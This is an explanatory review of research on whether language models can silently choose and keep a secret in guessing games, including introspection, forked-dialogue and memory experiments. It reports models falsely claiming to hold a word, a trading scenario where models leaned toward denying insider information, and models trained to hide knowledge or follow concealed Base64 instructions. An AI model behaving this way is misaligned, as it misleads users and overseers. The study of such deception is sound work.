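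Gemma's use of the line break looks like pre-caching, and its absence in smaller Gemma models would fit the trend with size. But Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and showed no such effect. The rhyme may also help Gemma choose the first word of the second line, in which case breadcrumbs could explain the effect. To test which explanation is right, someone would have to train a model of Gemma's size without the t > s terms and see whether the effect disappeared.

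Neither explanation fits the arithmetic problems well. After "B = 2 + 3" in the problem, the next token is punctuation, so the model doesn't need the sum to predict it. Yet probes could often read the 5 there, and patching that equation hardly changed the "B = 5" that Qwen2.5-7B wrote later. The model seems to have partly computed a value that it used neither immediately nor later. Perhaps it learned to add such numbers automatically, because in most text a sum is soon followed by its result.

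In the guessing game, a secret number doesn't help predict the words "I have one", so breadcrumbs wouldn't lead the model to store one there. Pre-caching could, but only if storing a number made later tokens easier to predict, which it usually wouldn't in transcripts of games between people.

### One reply at a time

In almost all of these cases, the model works out or retrieves something that the text largely determines. Four given numbers determine whether their sum is even, and a line that ends in "fright" limits the possible rhymes. The model has more freedom when it chooses between "rabbit" and "habit", or between two conflicting documents, but the researchers didn't show that the same text could lead to different hidden values. A model could therefore make all of these choices and still be unable to pick a secret number that varies from game to game.

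They also last only a short time. The rhyme has to last for about eight tokens and the verdict for a few dozen at most, while the answers that Cox and colleagues found come before a short piece of reasoning in the same reply. No user asks a new question in between. The model also goes on to write the value down, whereas in a guessing game it may have to answer ten questions about a number that it never writes.

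## Is a model's report of its silent choice evidence that it chose?

When a guessing game ends, the player usually asks what the number was, and the model names one as if it had had it all along. Such a report is evidence of an earlier choice only if the model would be less likely to make it without one. In terms of odds,

odds of a choice, given the report = odds before the report × P(report | choice) / P(report | no choice).

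If a model is equally likely to say "I have one" whether or not it has chosen a number, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1 and the report shouldn't change our opinion. The ratio is probably close to 1 for most of the chat models in the published number games, because they say they have a number and then answer as if they don't.

### The "DONE" experiment

Shkolnikov tested Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B in a game. The prompt listed ten two-digit numbers, labelled 0 to 9, and told the model to choose one secretly, not to reveal it and to reply only "DONE". His software then wrote "DONE" itself, so the word would have appeared whether or not the model had chosen a number.

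The software also wrote five questions with yes/no answers. Two of the answers together ruled out every option except number 8 on the list, and the other three were true of all ten. The software saved the model's state at six points, from just after "DONE" to the end of the questions. At each point, it asked "Which option did you choose?" in eight neutral wordings, each time starting from a fresh copy of the saved state. Shkolnikov read off the probability the model gave to each of the ten labels instead of letting it write an answer.

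| What the text contained before the question | What the models reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread over the ten options |
| "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice that the model had made by sampling | The sampled choice, in about 99% of branches |

In a separate test with a stated secret, both models answered correctly in all 160 cases when asked for the number itself instead of its label.

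In the second row of the table, the secret was in the text, so the results don't show that the models can keep a hidden value. But the models evidently understood the question and were willing to answer it, even though the prompt still told them not to reveal their choice. So the spread in the first row is unlikely to come from the models misunderstanding the question or trying to keep their choice secret.

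In the third row, the software put a randomly picked option into the conversation. The models could then answer questions about the choice from the text, and they did so reliably. When Shkolnikov asked why they had chosen an option, they gave reasons for the one in the text. When the prompt supplied a reason in advance (that option 8 was "an even-numbered option"), they gave that reason. A fluent explanation is therefore no better evidence of an earlier choice than the number itself.

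### One prompt or many?

A spread of answers is evidence against a text-determined choice only if the answers all come from the same prompt. Suppose a researcher pools the answers to ten differently worded prompts. The pooled answers will be evenly spread if the model gives each of ten options a 10% probability after every prompt, but also if each prompt makes the model certain of a different option. In the first case the model has no choice to report, while in the second it may have made a text-determined choice every time.

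If S is the reported option and X is the prompt, the entropy of the pooled answers has two parts:

H(S) = H(S|X) + I(S; X).

H(S) is the sum of H(S|X), the average uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known, and I(S; X), the *mutual information*, which comes from differences between prompts. H(S) is about 3.32 bits in both examples, but it is all H(S|X) in the first and all I(S; X) in the second.

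Shkolnikov's method can measure H(S|X) directly, because he reads ten probabilities from one saved state. His result most naturally means that the models spread their probability across the options after one fixed prompt, but he gives no figure for this, such as the average share of the most likely option. In his example of wandering answers, a model outputs 3, then 7, then 1, then 8 at successive points in a game. A model that put all its probability on one number at each point could produce the same sequence. His evidence against a choice determined by the text is therefore weaker than his case against a choice particular to each run, which relies only on the fact that identical text gives identical activations.

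When he asked also matters, because by the end of the questions only option 8 fits the scripted answers. A player that had chosen nothing but kept track of the game would then name 8 with certainty. A spread of options at that point would mean the models had failed to use the answers. The best time to look for a choice is immediately after "DONE".

Two of Shkolnikov's other conditions could help answer this question. In one, the prompt ends with "Pick one of them", which measures the model's ordinary preferences. In the other, a different player has supposedly chosen, and the model only relays that player's answers. If the probabilities were as spread out in both conditions as in the original game, the instruction to choose secretly would seem to have had no effect. Shkolnikov doesn't report the probabilities for either condition.

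Even a perfectly uniform spread wouldn't prove that the activations contain no number. The model might have one that it can't report, just as people can be influenced by something they can't name. But such a number wouldn't help much in a guessing game unless the model could use it in its yes/no answers.

### Drifting beliefs

Luo and colleagues concluded from forked dialogues that models' hidden beliefs drift. They reasonably require that a character played by a model have the same goal ten questions later, even if nobody has mentioned it since. They represent the goal after turn t as a probability distribution P(t) over the ten candidates, and estimate it from the model's response to "What is the specific target's index you selected?"

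The method has several strengths. The question can't influence later turns of the main game, and each candidate has a one-digit label, so a single token shows how the model divides its probability among them. The ordinary models ran at temperature 0, so sampling can't explain why their answers change.

| Model | Numbers | Numbers, with reasoning | Objects | Objects, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
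| GPT-4o | 43.4% | – | 22.6% | – |
| Seed-1.6 | 17.4% | 28.6% | 11.3% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38.5% | 54.3% | 37.7% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 71.2% | 12.3% | 33.4% |

The table gives the share of turns on which the reported choice changed. Luo and colleagues suggest that reasoning can increase drift in the number game because the models overthink a simple task. A simpler explanation may be that the software discarded the reasoning after each turn, as many products do, so the model had to come up with a number again each time. At least some of the reasoning models also couldn't run at temperature 0, so sampling could have changed the result.

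The researchers also measured how far the distribution moved from one turn to the next, using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D = Σ P(t)(e) ln[P(t)(e) / P(t−1)(e)],

where the sum runs over the candidates e. D is 0 if nothing changes. For DeepSeek-v3.1 in the object game, D averaged only 0.09, although the reported object changed on 37.7% of turns. Even if all the movement happened on those turns, D averaged about 0.09/0.377 = 0.24 on them. When two objects with probabilities of 90% and 10% trade places, D is about 1.8. A value of 0.24 corresponds to a swap between 67% and 33%. So DeepSeek seems mostly to have wavered between objects that it rated almost equally, which is hard to describe as giving up one belief for another.

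The movements in the number game were larger, with averages of 0.62 to 0.99, and some of the models may have switched between confident answers. But D also rises when a player hasn't settled on a number. Each time an ideal deferring player answers a question, D equals −ln of the probability it gave to that answer. If the game starts with ten equally likely candidates and ends with one, these values add up to ln 10, or about 2.3.

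Shkolnikov replies that a choice has to exist before it can drift. His evidence is that the drift nearly disappeared once the prompt stated a secret. He also reproduced Luo and colleagues' instruction for the model to set aside its other instructions when the question appears. This wording changed the answers mainly when the prompt stated no secret, as we would expect if the question helps to create the answer.

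The two papers differ less on the facts than on how to describe them. Luo and colleagues already say in their abstract that goals shift unless the target is in the model's context, though neither of their results tables includes a condition where it is. Shkolnikov provides one. The practical warning from Luo and colleagues also holds despite his objection, because a model that names a different goal every few turns is a poor basis for a stable character, whether or not it ever had a goal.

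But his comparison can't distinguish a model that never chose from one that chose and then lost its choice. A secret in the prompt can't be lost, because the model can look it up again. After "DONE", his models might have leaned toward an option determined by the text, and later questions might have changed that leaning. Some of the drift in his game was also unavoidable, because the scripted answers eventually exclude every option except option 8, so any consistent player that started with a different favourite would have to change it. The condition with five questions that exclude nothing would remove this problem, but he doesn't report a separate drift rate for it.

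### Reports that track what is in the activations

Some self-reports do depend on the state they describe. Lindsey sets out four requirements for calling a report introspective, which apply well to the sentence "I've thought of a number". The report must be accurate, so there must be a number. It must be *grounded*, meaning that it would change if the number were absent. It must not be inferred from the model's own earlier text. It should also come from a representation of the state, such as "I have a number in mind", and not just from a tendency to produce a particular word.

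The last requirement excludes a trivial case. If a researcher stimulates the part of a model that makes it say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become likely. Swapping one sport for another in the think-of-a-sport experiment could have changed the model's answer in the same way.

Lindsey designed the main experiment to make this shortcut harder. Lindsey told a Claude model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" to the activations, from just before the trial began until the end of the reply. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting something before mentioning the word, named the concept correctly and wrote coherently.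 Another model judged the replies.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.1 | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept vector at the best layer and strength | About 20% successes |
| No injection | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Random vector, at a greater strength | Reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials |
| Prompt that also invites the model to name any concept if it detects nothing | 18% detections in 50 trials |
| "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" with a concept vector | "Yes" in 42% of trials, up from 20%, but only 2 of 50 replies hinted at the concept |

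A model strongly inclined to say "dust" might claim to detect a thought because that would let it mention dust. The alternative prompt in the fourth row let the model mention dust whether or not it claimed to detect a thought, and the result hardly changed. The same injections also didn't make the model say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so they don't simply turn a "no" into a "yes".

By these numbers, a correct report of an injection is stronger evidence than "I have one" is. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, so such a report is at least roughly seven times as likely with an injection as without one. The absence of a report is much less informative. If half of all trials had an injection, it would lower the probability of one only from 50% to 44%. In one trial with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought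 but added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed", so the concept was affecting its words even though it reported that nothing was there.

The 20% comes from the setting that worked best. Performance also depended on training. None of the other publicly released Claude models in the study gave a false alarm either, but some variants trained to avoid refusals often did. The base models, which had no training as assistants, gave correct reports no more often than false alarms. Lindsey ran these tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results may not apply to newer models.

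This experiment also differs greatly from a secret choice because the vector was still in place while the model answered, so the model didn't have to remember anything. In a second experiment, which comes closer, Lindsey injected a word only at the positions of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model which word it was thinking about. In separate runs with the same injection, the model had to copy out the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance on the two tasks combined, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. They could therefore report something from earlier activations without mistaking it for part of the text. Gurnee and colleagues also confined the edit to an earlier message in their injected-thought tests.

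In all these cases, the researcher chose the concept. The results make it plausible that a model could report a silent choice if it made one, but they don't show that the model makes one when a user asks it to.

### Accepting a planted word

Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model recognises an answer as its own. The model read a sentence, and the user asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude models typically called it an accident.

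Lindsey then repeated the conversation but added the vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1's answers more often described the word as intended. The visible text was the same, so the model must have used its earlier activations to answer.

Several controls make this more convincing. The vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, nor did the "bread" vector when Lindsey added it after the planted reply, at the question about intention. The model could still copy the sentence exactly when asked. The effect was strongest in layers slightly past the middle of the model, while the two experiments with injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

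Lindsey interprets this as the model consulting its earlier intentions. A weaker possibility is that the injection made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural response. The model would then be judging how well the word fits its internal version of the context, not remembering a plan to say it. Either way, the report depends on earlier activations, which the "DONE" experiment could not establish for a secret number.

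The result also shows how a grounded report can be false. The model had not written "bread", and the idea came from the researcher. When the model accepted the word, it also invented a reason bread had come to mind. In one example, it noticed that its explanation was strange and withdrew it.

The same method could test a silent choice. After "I have one", a researcher could write "It was 3" as the model's answer and ask whether the model had meant to say that. A model that had stored 7 should reject 3 and accept 7, while one that had stored nothing might accept any number on the list. Moving a stored 7 from another game into the activations at "I have one" should make the model accept 7. The test would have to cover every number, since a model could accept 7 more readily just because people often pick it.

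### What GPT-5.1 admitted

A model's report that it has no word might be more trustworthy than a report that it has one, because it goes against the game the model is playing. Baldelli and colleagues obtained such a report on 25 November 2025, after asking ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.1, to host Hangman without revealing the word. ChatGPT claimed to have thought of a word, printed five blanks and, when they asked about the letter A, replied that the word had no A.

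They then asked the model to pause the game and be completely honest. When they asked whether the word appeared anywhere in the conversation, the model replied that the word didn't appear and that it had no hidden place to store one. It wrote that its claim to be thinking of a word "was role-play, not an actual stored state".

The model's admission that it didn't have a word is probably true, but the question was leading. The researchers had asked the model to look only at the conversation and, if it couldn't see the word there, to "admit that you don't actually 'have' the word right now". The model can do the first part without introspection, by checking the transcript. The second part assumes that the model has a word only if the word has been written down. Even a model that had silently chosen a word would have had to deny having one to follow these instructions, because the word wouldn't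 appear in the conversation.

GPT-5.1 could also have learned the rest of its answer from its training data, which probably includes many explanations of how chatbots work. Lindsey similarly notes that a model may accurately describe itself as a transformer because it was trained to, without examining anything inside itself. GPT-5.1's general claim about storage also goes too far, because a transformer can carry information forward in its activations, as the rhyme experiments show. The open question is whether GPT-5.1 had stored a word in this game.

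Testing whether the admission was introspective requires a model that sometimes has an unwritten word and sometimes doesn't. A researcher could patch a word into the activations of an open model, check that its answers about letters match that word, and then ask neutrally, with and without the patch, whether it has a word in mind. If the answer is no both times, the model is repeating what it has learned about language models. If the answer is yes only with the patch, the report is based on the model's internal state. The low success rate for injected thoughts suggests that current models might often fail to report a word that was present.

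Baldelli and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both eventually made a similar admission. For Gemini, a summary of its hidden reasoning provided independent evidence. It showed the model choosing "GALAXY" on the first turn, then referring to "JUNGLE" on the second to justify its answer that there was no A. The summary is much stronger evidence that Gemini had no fixed word than its own admission is.

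### A lie, a role or an error?

Baldelli and colleagues call the models' behaviour "deceptive compliance" because the models continued the game instead of saying that they couldn't play it. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting information that a system has, with the intention of misleading someone in order to achieve something. By this definition, falsely saying "I've thought of a number" is deceptive only if the model represents the fact that it hasn't chosen one and makes the claim because the player will believe it. The guessing games don't test either condition.

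The second condition is testable in principle. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models played an automated trader that had bought shares after a confidential tip. When asked whether they had received non-public information, they leaned more towards denying it if their manager didn't already know. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, even though the answer had no effect on the trader's profits. It fell to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when he worded the question negatively. Researchers could run a similar test with the guessing game by telling the model that the player can already see whether it has a number. If the model then claimed to have one much less often, that would be some evidence that it makes the claim in order to mislead.

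Role play better describes the ordinary case. The user asks for a host with a secret, and the model writes what such a host would say, much as Shanahan and colleagues describe. *There is no one there*, the LessWrong post that describes the forked number game with a Mistral model, reaches the same view. It also reports the same contradiction for Claude Opus 4.6 but doesn't print the conversation.

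If a model claims to have made a silent choice only because it is playing a role, it should drop the claim when the user sincerely steps outside the game. GPT-5.1 did, but only after the researchers had suggested the answer. A neutral question before the game begins, such as whether the model can keep a word in mind without writing it, would be more informative. If the model sincerely answers yes and then fails, it is wrong about its own abilities. It may have learned from human writing that anyone who agrees to think of a number then has one. A model could also play a role during the game and still be mistaken when the user asks seriously in the same conversation.

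*There is no one there* goes further and takes the false claim as a reason to doubt everything models report about their inner lives. Commenters objected that people also give false accounts of their own thinking. One argued that storing a number should be easy for a transformer, but that training may never have rewarded it. Gunnar Zarncke, who designed the experiment, commented that it no longer seems to reveal much about consciousness, though it does show a failure of introspection. That narrower conclusion seems right. The models' success with some injected concepts shows that one false kind of report doesn't make all the others worthless, and their many failures are a reason to test each kind separately.

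Gemini's game with "GALAXY" doesn't fit any of the three descriptions. If the summary of its reasoning is accurate, Gemini had chosen a word when it started the game, so its opening claim was true. The claim became misleading on the next turn, when the model no longer used that word.

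## What makes a secret last across turns?

In published experiments, models have reliably kept a secret word across turns only when they could reread it in text or when training had built it into their weights. Baldelli and colleagues provide the best evidence about written secrets because they tested the same models with and without somewhere to write.

### Hangman and a patient with a secret

The experiments used four open models that write hidden reasoning: GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 32 and 235 billion. Each model played two games. In the first, it hosts Hangman. In the second, it plays a patient whose medical condition it has privately chosen, and answers a trainee doctor's yes/no questions about symptoms. A simple program plays the guesser in both games.

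After four turns, the researchers fork the conversation into copies. In one copy, they ask the model to reveal the secret. In each of the others, they ask whether the secret is a particular candidate. The five candidates are the revealed secret and four others that still fit. The model passes if it says yes to the revealed secret and no to the other four. It can fail in four ways.

| Failure | What happens if the revealed word is "planet" |
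|---|---|
| Leakage | The model had already named "planet" during the game |
| Over-confirmation | It says yes to "planet" and to at least one other word |
| State substitution | It says no to "planet" but yes to at least one other word |
| All denial | It says no to all five words |

Each model played 50 games of each kind in every condition, at a temperature of 0.3. The next table shows the percentage of games each model passed.

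| Game and model | No memory | Four retrieval systems | All hidden reasoning kept | Private note, model decides when to write | Private note, updated every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–6 | 94 | 50 | 76 |
| Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | 12 | 6–14 | 82 | 72 | 98 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 32B | 4 | 2–6 | 94 | 12 | 92 |
| Hangman, Qwen3 235B | 12 | 2–8 | 98 | 78 | 100 |
| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 20B | 2 | 0–4 | 66 | 46 | 70 |
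| Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | 26 | 2–50 | 54 | 50 | 96 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 32B | 12 | 8–20 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B | 14 | 6–28 | 82 | 26 | 56 |

In the condition without memory, the software deleted the hidden reasoning after each turn. A model may therefore have chosen a word in its reasoning and lost it before the first guess. These games tested whether the visible text alone led the model to one consistent word, and it usually didn't.

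The kinds of failure give some idea of what the models were doing instead. Suppose a deferring player considers the five candidates equally likely. At a temperature of 1, it would say yes to each with probability 20%. A temperature of 0.3 exaggerates the preference for "no", so it would say yes to each only about 1% of the time and deny all five in about 95% of games. GPT-OSS 20B usually did deny them all, especially as the patient. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that it would rather reject every candidate than invent a secret, but a player that simply followed the odds would do the same. GPT-OSS 120B often said yes to several words in Hangman, which such a player would almost never do, so it may have a bias towards agreeing. (The models reason before they answer, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

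A player that defers its choice can still pass if it strongly favours one answer, as in other forked dialogues. GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured "planet" in Hangman and sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in the diagnosis game. If a player without a stored condition gave sarcoidosis a probability of 60% and the other four candidates 10% each, it would pass about 78% of games at this temperature. This may help explain why GPT-OSS 120B passed 26% of diagnosis games with no memory and 50% with one of the retrieval systems.

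The retrieval systems (Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS) save information from a conversation and later look up what seems relevant. In one Hangman game, Mem0 had saved the user's wish to guess the letter "h" and the request for a lowercase English word, but not the word itself, which had never appeared in the visible conversation. But the model that updates the private note after every turn also receives the hidden reasoning. A retrieval system with access to the same reasoning might do much better, so the comparison doesn't show that retrieval is the wrong kind of memory.

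### Notes and retained reasoning

The private note has sections for plans, facts and current observations. In one Hangman game, the facts section listed "planet" as the secret word, along with its length, the letters guessed and the remaining lives. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of Hangman games when the note was updated after every turn, but 12% when the model decided when to write.

The table gives results for the simplest way of updating a note, rewriting all of it. Baldelli and colleagues also tried adding and deleting single lines, and making small edits like those a programmer makes to code. With updates after every turn, these two methods rarely beat rewriting and sometimes did far worse. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 20B scored 76% with rewriting, but 56% and 30% with the other two.

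Qwen3 32B passed at most 20% of diagnosis games regardless of the type of memory it had, largely because it tended to name the condition during the game. The test counts this as a failure even though the model had retained its secret. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model too willing to reveal information, but they don't test this.

They describe retained reasoning as an upper bound, but the note updated every turn scored higher in five of the table's eight rows. Some of these gaps may be due to chance. They repeated the Hangman test on GPT-OSS 120B, copying the conversation after two, four, six or eight turns. Retained reasoning then scored between 94% and 100%, compared with 82% in the table. The updated note scored 96% to 98%, and the model without memory scored 8% to 18%.

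Retained reasoning uses about ten times as many tokens as the other methods because it grows on every turn, while the note usually stays below 100 tokens. But this count includes only the private text that the model reads before it replies. Updating the note requires another model call after each reply, with the conversation, the latest reasoning and the old note as input, so the saving in total computation is probably less than tenfold.

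### Choosing a word and losing it

The condition without memory resembles many real products, which also delete a model's reasoning between turns. When Gemini 3 changed its Hangman word from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE", which also has six letters, it had already printed six blanks. The blanks were the only trace of "GALAXY" in the visible conversation, so a model that could no longer read its earlier reasoning could tell only how long its word was.

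The rules on keeping earlier reasoning have changed quickly. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, an OpenAI guide from the time of o3 and o4-mini, describes software that discards reasoning after each turn, as does OpenAI's guide for GPT-5.5. More recent OpenAI documentation describes a setting that developers can use to make reasoning from all earlier turns available to models that support it. According to OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, the models that support it are GPT-5.6 and later.

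Anthropic has changed its rules too. Its software used to ignore all reasoning from previous turns, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, only some Claude models now keep that reasoning by default.

| Models | What happens to reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | The software discards it |
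| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later | The developer can make it available |
| Claude Opus before 4.5, Sonnet before 4.6, and Haiku up to 4.5 | The software removes it when the user sends a new message |
| Claude Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | The model can read it if the application sends it back |

These rules apply to developers who build their own applications. For the Claude app, Anthropic explains only that the product handles the reasoning for users, so it is unclear how long a secret lasts there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Baldelli and colleagues tested in the app, is one of the models that lose their reasoning. If the app followed the same rule, any word that Sonnet chose in its reasoning would have disappeared before the first guess.

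Whether an open model's reasoning is kept depends on the software around the model. Fireworks AI, which hosts such models, requires developers to send the reasoning back when a model thinks between tool calls. In the accompanying diagram, the reasoning is kept through one turn and starts over in the next.

Even a product that keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns can lose a secret. Recent Claude models adjust how much they reason based on the request's difficulty, and Anthropic notes that they may skip reasoning for a simple request. "Think of a number" could easily count as simple, and then there would be no written number to keep. Switching models can also lose the secret, because some models can't read each other's reasoning. A conversation that moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 loses the earlier reasoning. In very long conversations, software may replace older turns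 with a summary, which might leave out the number.

### Other places to write a secret

An encoded secret avoids these problems because it stays in the visible conversation. *The Stateless AI Guessing Game* uses this approach because the early models could reread only the transcript, so guessing their object was like playing with "an amnesiac". But the player can read the transcript too. In Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, the number 7 becomes "Nw==", which any online decoder can reverse. If the model writes the word in Hindi, the player can use a translation app. The model can also make a mistake when it encodes the word, and the player may not notice until the end.

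When Baldelli and colleagues challenged Gemini, it offered to print a *hash* of its word, a short code that software can calculate from the word but can't easily reverse. If the model names a different word at the end, that word's hash won't match the printed one. But the model can't read the word back from the hash either, so the hash can't replace a memory. The player could also calculate the hash of every word in a dictionary and find the match. Adding a long random string to the word before calculating the hash would prevent this, but the model would then have to keep the string secret until the end of the game, which is the same problem as keeping the word secret.

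An application can instead choose the secret and put it in the *system prompt*, the instructions it gives a model before the conversation starts. Models can use such a secret very reliably, as Shkolnikov's test with a stated choice showed. However, the model doesn't choose the secret, and a persistent user may persuade it to repeat its instructions. The secret may also influence what the model writes, as it did in Holtzman and West's stories.

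A random-number tool gives the model a larger part, because the model calls the tool, ordinary software draws a number, and the result becomes part of the conversation. Drawing at random also avoids the model's bias towards certain words. In the Hangman experiments, GPT-OSS 20B chose "python" more often than any other word, and Qwen3 235B tended to choose "apple", so a player who knew this could make a good first guess. The tool's result can also remain after hidden reasoning is deleted. In Anthropic's example for older Claude models, the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns but keeps the tool calls and their results. The player must not be able to see those results, but some interfaces display them.

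### Secrets in the weights

A secret can last without appearing in any text if training builds it into the model. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Gemma 2 9B to play a game like Taboo, in which the model gives hints about a word without saying it. Each version learned one word, such as "gold" or "moon", from 300 conversations that contained hints and guesses but never the word itself.

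To check that a model had learned its secret word, the researchers asked it for hints about a word of its choice. The trained models chose their secret words about as reliably as an untrained model that had the word in its prompt. Training had fixed each model's word before the conversation began, so the word would be the same in every conversation, as it is for the agent that always plays "apple" in Hangman. To a user, though, it might look as if the model had silently made a free choice and then kept to it.

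The same researchers trained other Gemma models to act on the user's gender while denying they knew it. They also trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to follow a Base64-encoded instruction in the prompt without revealing it. Llama's secret is therefore in the text, like an encoded number in a guessing game.

In a further test, a small language model tried to guess each secret from one reply and some extra information. When the reply contained useful hints, readings from the secret-keeper's activations generally improved the guesses. The same readings from the untrained Gemma models didn't help, so the useful information came from the training.

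The Taboo word was much harder to find when the user directly asked the model to reveal it. Nearly all the methods failed, including those that read the activations. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without using the word, so the word is active in only some of the replies. Likewise, a model in the guessing game doesn't need its number to write "I have one", so a real secret could be hard to detect at that point, even if it became active as soon as the user asked "is it above 5?".

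In an earlier draft, reading the activations worked far better on the Taboo models. The researchers had trained those models only on conversations related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it even when it wasn't needed. When they later added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data, the methods became much less effective. Strong results on a model trained to have a secret may therefore be due more to its training than to how secrets work in general.

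The best method for finding the gender and Base64 secrets was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This doesn't require access to the activations. Methods of this kind helped the guesser find these secrets more than 90% of the time. They worked less well on the Taboo models, whose training strongly suppresses the English word, but asking for the word in another language improved the results.

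Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a second model to answer questions about the first one's activations. They tested it on 20 Taboo models, using prompts that tried to extract the secret word and replies that didn't reveal it. The second model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read activations. It had never seen activations from a model with a trained secret, so it couldn't have learned from examples what these secrets look like.

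*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports better results using 500 hint games for each of 21 Taboo models. It takes activations only from the fixed markers that open the model's turns, then looks for groups of activations that the trained model produces and the untrained one doesn't. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret was among the four words closest to at least one of these groups, and in 12 it was the closest word. These figures aren't comparable with the 21%, because this method draws on hundreds of games and can suggest several words.

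Two more studies support the finding that these models carry information they don't reveal. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a Taboo model could keep the secret word out of its replies while other tools still recovered it from the activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes in words how training changed a model's activations. For every Taboo version of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, the descriptions included terms related to the game, such as "secret word" or "hint". An investigator could tell from such terms that a model has a secret, but not what the secret is.

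### Does writing the secret down avoid the question?

A written secret is enough for someone who just wants to play Hangman. People who host the game often write the word on paper, and this still counts as choosing one. A written secret is less dependable for the medical student, since Qwen3 235B failed 44% of diagnosis games even with the note updated every turn.

None of these remedies tests whether a model can choose a number silently and keep it, because the secret is either in text that the model reads or fixed by training.

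The remedies are still useful as controls. Qwen3 235B passed 12% of Hangman games without memory and all 50 with the updated note, so it evidently could process the questions and would confirm its word when someone named it. In the number game of Huang and colleagues, a model might have answered "no" every time to hide a number it had. That explanation is much less plausible in Hangman, because the same model answered "yes" when the note contained the word.

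Baldelli and colleagues go further and say that such tasks require private memory, based partly on their impossibility theorem. Their experiments show that the four models they tested needed it, at least without special training. A model trained to work out its word from the opening message might pass without private memory.
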